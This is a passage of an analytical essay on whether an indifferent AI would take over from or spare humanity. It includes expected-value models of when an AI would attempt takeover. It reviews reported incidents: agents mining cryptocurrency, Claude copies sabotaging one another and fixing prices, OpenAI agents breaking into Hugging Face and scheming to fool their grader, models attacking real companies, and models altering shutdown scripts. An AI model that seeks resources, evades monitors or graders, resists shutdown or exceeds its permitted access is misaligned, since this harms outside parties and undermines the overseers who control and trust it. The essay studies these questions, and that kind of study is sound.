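Such caution may last only until the AI gets stronger. Suppose an AI has a 30 percent chance of taking over if it tries now and would have a 95 percent chance in five years. If there is a 50 percent chance that people replace it before then, waiting gives it about a 48 percent chance of taking over (0.5 × 0.95), so it behaves well and waits. If the chance of replacement is 80 percent, waiting gives it only a 19 percent chance, and a weak AI with little to lose might try at once.

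One commenter on Soares's post thought it at least feasible that the first AI to try to wipe out humanity would be too weak to succeed. A failed attempt would warn people, who might then keep later systems under tighter control. But a careful AI would avoid giving such a warning.

Commenters disagree about how an AI could become strong enough. One estimated that the mathematician John von Neumann's brain ran on about 20 watts, so a million minds as efficient as his would use 20 megawatts, which costs about $1,000 an hour at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. This is a claim about what physics allows, since nobody knows how to build such minds. Another commenter argued that thinking alone can't quickly supply robots, materials, cooling, money and other necessities, and doubted that any AI could get around all these limits within days.

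An AI wouldn't have to overcome these obstacles alone. Companies are likely to build robots, factories and power stations for AIs to run, because doing so is profitable. An AI that already ran them would mainly have to stop taking orders, which would be much easier than conquering them in a war. Premise 6 is therefore much more plausible for an AI that people have come to depend on than for one that has just appeared in a laboratory.

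### One AI or many

If a single AI gains complete control, people have nobody to flee to, but that is also when sparing them takes the smallest share of its resources. Christiano estimates that guarding against people would take less than a trillionth of those resources, and the researcher Carl Shulman added that even several superintelligent police for every human would not take much. Such an AI would have little reason to fear people, so their survival would depend on whether it had any motive to keep them alive. Tarsney's results suggest that most agents would find such near-total power attractive.

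The more AIs there are, the more likely it is that at least one cares enough to protect people. If each of ten AIs has an independent 20 percent chance of caring that much, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89 percent. But having more AIs also makes it more likely that at least one is willing to wreck the planet. If the chance for each AI is again 20 percent, the total is the same 89 percent, and a protective AI would have to be strong enough to stop the destructive one.

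Competition also means an AI gives up more by protecting people. Suppose two equal AIs each double their industry every month. If one pauses for a month to protect people, it ends up half the size of the other, and its share of the total falls from a half to a third. A lone AI would lose less than a billionth of its resources from the same delay. The two could agree to slow down together, but AIs able to make agreements might also agree to divide the Earth between them and leave people out. European colonial powers conquered much of the world even though they repeatedly fought one another.

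The number of AIs depends partly on how fast they improve. If one went from human level to superintelligence in a few hours, others would have no time to catch up. One commenter on Soares's post, who expected this step to take less than six months, thought there was at most an 80 percent chance of several competing groups. He also thought the groups would very likely cooperate against people, leaving them no better off than under a single AI.

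### What each reason protects

People could survive under an AI's rule without having any say in their future. Thompson recognizes this when he applies his model to slavery, where a patient slave owner would give people food, healthcare and education if that increased their output. The table shows what each reason would protect if it worked.

| Reason to spare people | Human lives | Human control | Once people are no longer useful |
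|---|---|---|---|
| Sparing them is cheap | Only if the AI has some other motive | No | Still cheap, but still needs a motive |
| The AI cares slightly | Yes, if it cares about actual people | Not necessarily | Lasts |
| Other civilizations might reward it | Perhaps, or only as stored copies | No | Lasts while the AI expects a reward |
| People have something to trade | While they can afford to live | Partly, while the AI respects their property | Ends |
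| The AI lives off what they produce | Yes | No | Ends |
| People can move to a rival AI | While the rival wants them | A little | Ends, unless the rival cares about them |
| The AI might lose a fight | Yes | Yes | Lasts until the AI is strong enough |

An indifferent AI's only strong reason to leave people in control is the risk of losing a fight. That reason weakens as people hand over more of their factories, power stations and weapons to AI. Once the AI is sure of winning and has no use for people, the only reason left in the table is the hope of a reward from someone it may never meet.

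## What trained AI systems have done without being asked

The case for premises 2 to 6 mostly concerns machines that nobody has built. But since late 2025, AI developers have published several records of trained agents that gathered computing power, passwords or control of shared machines without being told to. Their relevance to the argument depends on whether anyone planned the behaviour, whether it served a subgoal such as gaining resources or surviving, and whether the agent disregarded people or only its instructions. For example, an agent that breaks a rule against using the internet may still avoid harming people there.

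Much of the evidence about the models' motives is text they write while working out what to do. "Believed" and "wanted" are usually shorthand for what an agent wrote there.

### Mining during training

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes ROME, a language model for long jobs with software tools, such as repairing programs. Its developers trained it partly by reinforcement learning on Alibaba's cloud servers. A security system warned them that the training servers were probing the internal network and sending traffic typical of cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital coins by doing huge numbers of calculations. The developers first suspected an intruder or a badly configured network, but the warnings recurred at irregular times across different training runs. When they compared those times with the training records, they found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which ROME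 was running code, and the logs showed that ROME had started it. ROME had diverted processors from training to mining, and in one case it had also opened a connection from the cloud to an outside computer.

ROME mined cryptocurrency and made outside connections, though none of its tasks called for either. The developers call such actions "instrumental side effects" of training an agent to use tools. Cryptocurrency could have helped with almost any goal, but the developers don't report that ROME spent any or planned to, so it isn't clear that the mining served a goal. Imitation might explain the mining equally well. Criminals who break into cloud servers often use them to mine cryptocurrency, and the vast amount of text about computers that ROME learned from probably includes accounts of this.

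The mining cost the developers money and exposed them to legal trouble. The agent may have been indifferent to them, or it may not have known whose processors it was using. The developers treated the problem as a fault in training. They wrote tasks with similar temptations, produced examples of an agent handling them safely, and used these in later training.

### Three agents and one machine

Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 mentions agents that shut down rivals they shared resources with. The same month, Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) described an experiment on this kind of conflict, based on something the company had seen in real use. Researchers started three copies of the same Claude model and told each to rewrite a program that ran on a machine all three could reach. Each copy had to use a different programming language, and none knew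 about the others.

Copies of every model the researchers tested soon assumed that the other copies were obstructing them on purpose. They locked one another's accounts and left behind programs that kept shutting down their rivals' work. They disguised some of these programs as harmless, or as the work of another copy. The researchers ran the four-hour test 120 times with each model. With Claude Mythos 5, 98 percent of the runs ended in a truce. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either ended with one copy locking the others out or never settled. Mythos copies often locked out their rivals before reaching a truce, so the stronger models weren't simply less aggressive.

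This is closer to a demonstration of instrumental convergence than anything in the ROME case. The three copies had different goals, but each goal gave its copy the same reason to control the shared machine. Admittedly, the researchers chose goals that were bound to conflict.

But the copies weren't completely indifferent to each other. One copy of Mythos Preview considered removing the others' access and noted that this was "potentially harmful to real colleagues". In many of the truces, the copies apologised, removed their sabotage and asked for a human to decide.

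Some groups of Mythos 5 copies settled which language to use by holding a contest to see which ran fastest. The copy working in Rust looked for measures that seemed neutral but would probably favour Rust. The losers accepted the result and gave up on their users' instructions. If endless fighting gave each copy a 10 percent chance of finishing its job, and a fair contest gave it a one in three chance, it would be sensible for any of them to agree to the contest. But a copy whose only goal was to use its own language would start fighting again once it had lost. These copies kept to the agreement, which a paperclip maximizer would do only if breaking it led to fewer paperclips.

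Anthropic also saw unrequested behaviour in other group tests. Agents sharing a system with limited capacity flooded it with requests to get their own jobs through. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. In another test, agents that each ran a shop and tried to maximize its profit agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed the private channel, the agents matched one another's public prices to the penny. Nobody had told them to cheat customers, but higher prices served their goal, and they gave the customers' interests little or no weight.

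### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the records, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what they found in six days at its offices. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on a very persistent research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

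The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw. The agent must use only that flaw to retrieve a secret piece of data called a flag. Its makers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs can't be broken into this way, so many agents had impossible tasks. Wijk and colleagues explain that this was an accident, because it can be hard to tell whether a flaw can be exploited.

OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. One agent with an impossible task discovered that it could leave messages where the others would see them, and asked for help. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They could have got full marks by handing in these flags, because OpenAI's grader didn't check how agents had obtained them.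 But the agents believed that the grader would read the records of their work and reject any flag they had obtained by a forbidden method, so hundreds of them spent days looking for ways to fool it.

The agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. About 700 took part. At the height of the attack, over 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the message board joined in. To find out why, Wijk and colleagues had an AI system read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have more than one motive.

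| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the grader or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Gaining shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Carrying out another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The researchers didn't have time to check these classifications carefully. If they are roughly right, two-thirds of the agents sought passwords and infrastructure for general use, much as Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. Many had no clear idea how the attack would help them. The agent that made the most important breakthrough was looking for old records that might contain something new, and reasoned that it had plenty of computing allowance left.

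This is weaker evidence for instrumental convergence than it may seem, because all these agents had nearly the same goal, to pass the same kind of test. They also influenced one another, so the 700 participants can't be counted as 700 separate decisions to seek access. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* warns that when one copy of a model begins to misbehave, other copies are likely to follow. Copies can also make the same choice independently. Anthropic's researchers saw 18 of 30 agents, each working independently, give part of a project exactly the same name.

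### Agents that gave up their own runs

The agents on the message board did not consistently try to survive. Some of their research required experiments that could end an agent's run or make it fail its task, and they recruited others for these, especially those with little computing allowance left. One agent was given permission on the condition that it accept "permadeath", and it went ahead. Another promised to take part, then tried to put it off for two hours. A third agent pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that the reluctant agent's score was already lost and the result would help hundreds of others. The reluctant agent wrote that its gut feeling was not to throw away the rest of its allowance, but it apparently went through with the experiment.

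Suppose an agent has a 2 percent chance of passing, and an experiment that ends its run would raise the chances of 100 other agents by one percentage point each. An agent that cares only about its own score should refuse, because it would lose 0.02 expected passes and gain nothing, while one that counts everyone's passes equally should accept, because the others would gain one expected pass in total. Several of these agents reasoned in the second way. Similarly, the agent that started the message board gave its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and far more compute left.

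This behaviour is compatible with Bostrom's account of survival as a subgoal, because other copies would carry on. But it shows that a trained agent with a long task can know that its run may end and still not put its own survival first.

Other agents took fewer risks with their own success. One planned to interfere with the grader when it submitted its answer, but dropped the plan after estimating that interference would help in fewer than 5 percent of cases and might spoil its answer in more than 20 percent. An expected-utility maximizer with those estimates would have done the same.

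### What the agents thought of people

The agents' reasoning often acknowledged that their instructions put Hugging Face out of bounds, and Wijk and colleagues found no case in which an agent concluded that the attack was part of its task. One agent justified carrying on with the words "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Ethical doubts occasionally changed what an agent did. One considered the attack malicious and refused to join. Another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines, though it kept using stolen passwords. A third asked the message board for permission to email a researcher and request access to some data. Another agent objected that this would mean manipulating a real person, and the email was never sent.

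So at least some agents gave a little weight to people outside the test. They gave much more weight to other agents, freely sharing discoveries even when this couldn't improve their own scores, and writing about helping their "peers".

Among about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found only three to six in which an agent considered warning a human, and none of those agents did so. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their job. Others saw no easy way to report and didn't look for one, or alerted the message board instead. Agents also seldom wrote about hiding from people. At least 96 transcripts contained records that agents had falsified, but the ones the investigators noticed were small tests of a method for fooling the automatic grader.

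On the whole, these agents seem to have behaved as though people were irrelevant, which makes them more like the indifferent machine of premise 2 than a machine in revolt. But the setting may have encouraged this. Rodriguez notes that OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that stop ordinary users from hacking companies with its models, because it wanted to measure how well the models could hack. The agents had no user to talk to, and their assigned work was to break into software.

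The records also come from a selected group. If OpenAI started at least 20,000 agents, no more than 6 percent of them used the main message board. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, do most of the reading. They caught it making errors and adopting the point of view of the agents it was studying, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

### Claude and the real internet

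Four Claude models also entered real companies' systems during security tests. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a faulty setup had left them connected. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of what went wrong.

The company was most worried about Claude Mythos 5. To retrieve a flag, the model set out to publish harmful software on a public site where programmers download code. It needed an email address to register, and a phone number to get the email address, so it looked for cryptocurrency and tried to use other people's payment accounts. When this failed, it found a free email provider. Fifteen systems installed the software, and the model used passwords from one of them to enter a security company's database.

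Mythos 5 looked for money without being told to. It was trying to get a phone number, and ultimately the flag, so this is a clearer example of seeking resources as a subgoal than ROME's mining.

It is harder to tell whether the model was indifferent to people, because it kept writing that it was in a simulation. An agent that believes this may care about people but think that nobody can get hurt. Anthropic's researchers tried to separate the two explanations by going back to points in the transcript, changing the evidence the model saw and letting it continue. To see why this helps, suppose finishing the task is worth 9.5 points to an agent, and the attack does 100 units of harm if the internet is real.

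| Chance that the internet is real | Expected score if harm has no weight | If harm has a weight of 0.1 | If harm has a weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5 | 9.0 | 4.5 |
| 90% | 9.5 | 0.5 | −80.5 |
| 100% | 9.5 | −0.5 | −90.5 |

Mythos 5 behaved most like the agent in between the fully concerned agent, which stops when the internet is probably real, and the indifferent agent, which never stops. Stronger signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but had little effect on what it did. It stopped only when the researchers gave it unmistakable evidence. That counts against complete indifference, unless the model stopped only because it thought the real internet was off limits.

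The incident with Claude Opus 4.7 looks more like a case of a model disregarding limits. The model recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed it was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. The harm to the company would have been the same either way, so the model apparently held back more often because it lacked permission.

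A third model, which Anthropic uses only for research, spent a long time testing its surroundings and concluded that it was on a copy of the entire internet. It stopped attacking as soon as it realised its mistake. But in most of the reruns it kept attacking, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

Anthropic describes the problem as *recklessness*, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could do harm, and *biased reasoning*, interpreting evidence in whatever way allows the model to continue. Neither requires a goal beyond the task, and Anthropic found no sign of one. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model was willing to do something severely harmful about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about applying these figures to the real world because the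 newer models always first correctly identified the scenario as a simulation.

### Resistance to being switched off

The best-known evidence for a survival subgoal comes from staged tests. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) recall their earlier experiments, in which models from several companies would blackmail a user to avoid being shut down. They also report newer failures, including sabotaging code, assisting fraud and coaching whistleblowers. Coaching a whistleblower looks more like misplaced concern for people than indifference.

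In 2025, the research group Palisade Research ran a simpler test, giving models a series of easy maths problems. Partway through, a message warned that the machine would soon shut down. Some models altered the shutdown program and went on with the problems. A few did so even when instructed to allow the shutdown, though less often.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models resisted shutdown because they had received two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to let the machine shut down. When the researchers made clear that the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared in the models they tested. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (June 2026) likewise argues that experiments on shutdown resistance show less than people claim.

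A model that blocks a shutdown to finish its work is, in a sense, treating staying on as a subgoal. But if one clear instruction stops this behaviour, the model ranks its instructions above staying on. Defenders of premise 4 need an agent whose goal leads it to resist shutdown even when people have clearly told it to stop.

A test for such an agent could vary how much work is left. An agent that wants to stay on only to finish its work should resist a shutdown when fifty problems remain and accept one when none do. If it resisted equally in both cases, it might value survival for its own sake, or it might be acting out a story about a machine that fears death, as Kutasov and colleagues suspect of Claude's blackmail. A test with only one amount of work can't distinguish either of these from resistance meant to finish the work.

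### Subgoals or habits

Training may also explain the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI has said that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. According to Rodriguez, some of the training tasks were impossible too, and agents trained while an old message board existed found a new way to communicate during the test. If tricks like these sometimes earned a high score, reinforcement learning would have strengthened them. In its report on the incident, OpenAI points to habits that training had rewarded.

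Willingness to cooperate may have a similar origin. One researcher told Wijk and colleagues that OpenAI had trained its agents to work with other agents in some situations, which could explain why they took orders from strangers on the message board. The investigators didn't pursue this because their agreement with OpenAI excluded questions about how training had produced the behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* adds that security tests favour persistence and creative ways around obstacles, and that companies run them many thousands of times. These tests give an AI far more chances to misbehave like this than helping someone write letters does.

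Habit and instrumental convergence are compatible explanations. Access and computing power help with many tasks, so training on many tasks will tend to reward an agent for acquiring both. The agent may then keep seeking them out of habit when they no longer help, just as someone who grew up poor may keep saving string long after it stops being useful.

The two explanations lead to different predictions. An agent that works out its subgoals afresh should stop gathering passwords when they become useless, while an agent acting from habit might carry on. The agent that gave up its plan to interfere with the grader behaved like the first kind. The hundreds that attacked Hugging Face with only a vague hope of finding something behaved more like the second. Habits might be easier to prevent, because developers can remove the tasks that reward them, whereas any capable agent with a long task could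 work out the same subgoals again.

Neither explanation fits ROME very well. Its mining didn't help with its tasks, so it isn't obvious why training would have rewarded it.

### Anthropic's case that the goals are narrow

Anthropic generally thinks its models misbehave to complete the task they are working on. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* quotes the company as "fairly confident" that the bad behaviour it had seen in an earlier model, Mythos Preview, came from attempts to do what a user had asked, and not from "any unrelated hidden goal".

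If this is right, it is a reason to doubt that current systems have the lasting goals of their own that premise 3 requires. But the argument from indifference doesn't require a hidden goal, since a machine that turns the Earth into paperclips because somebody asked for them is also completing a task. Transformer points out that a more powerful model with similar tendencies might solve the climate crisis by getting rid of the people who cause it.

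The August Risk Report applied the same view to catastrophic harm. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low" because of the recent security incidents. According to a LessWrong post, *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic*, the most important premise in the report's reasoning is Anthropic's view that its models are unlikely to be able to plan and carry out bad behaviour without leaving signs that its monitoring would detect. Anthropic therefore treats the absence of such signs as evidence that the models have no hidden plans.

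How good this evidence is depends on how much the monitoring would catch. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a dangerous hidden goal, and then the monitoring finds nothing:

- If monitoring would detect such a goal 90 percent of the time, the chance falls to (0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9), or about 1 percent.
- If monitoring would detect it only 20 percent of the time, the chance falls to (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9), or about 8 percent.

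The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts that Anthropic's monitoring is good enough. Anthropic had overlooked break-ins by its own models until events at OpenAI prompted it to review about 141,000 test transcripts. thezvi also objects that Anthropic's report concentrates on AIs that do harm on purpose, when most of the damage at OpenAI was incidental to what the agents were trying to do. An indifferent AI would do this kind of incidental harm.

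The search of those transcripts found three of the four incidents, involving six separate runs, or about one run in 23,500. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Such behaviour seems rare, at least in forms the search could detect. But companies run agents on a large scale, and at the same rate, a million runs under similar conditions would produce about 43 attacks.

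The search also had to rely partly on what the models wrote. In July, Anthropic had reported that Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated, but the company later regretted making such strong claims based on the model's own words. Mythos 5 more readily acknowledged possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. Anthropic's trial monitors, which read a model's reasoning, missed the Mythos 5 incident because they also accepted the model's repeated statements that nothing was real.
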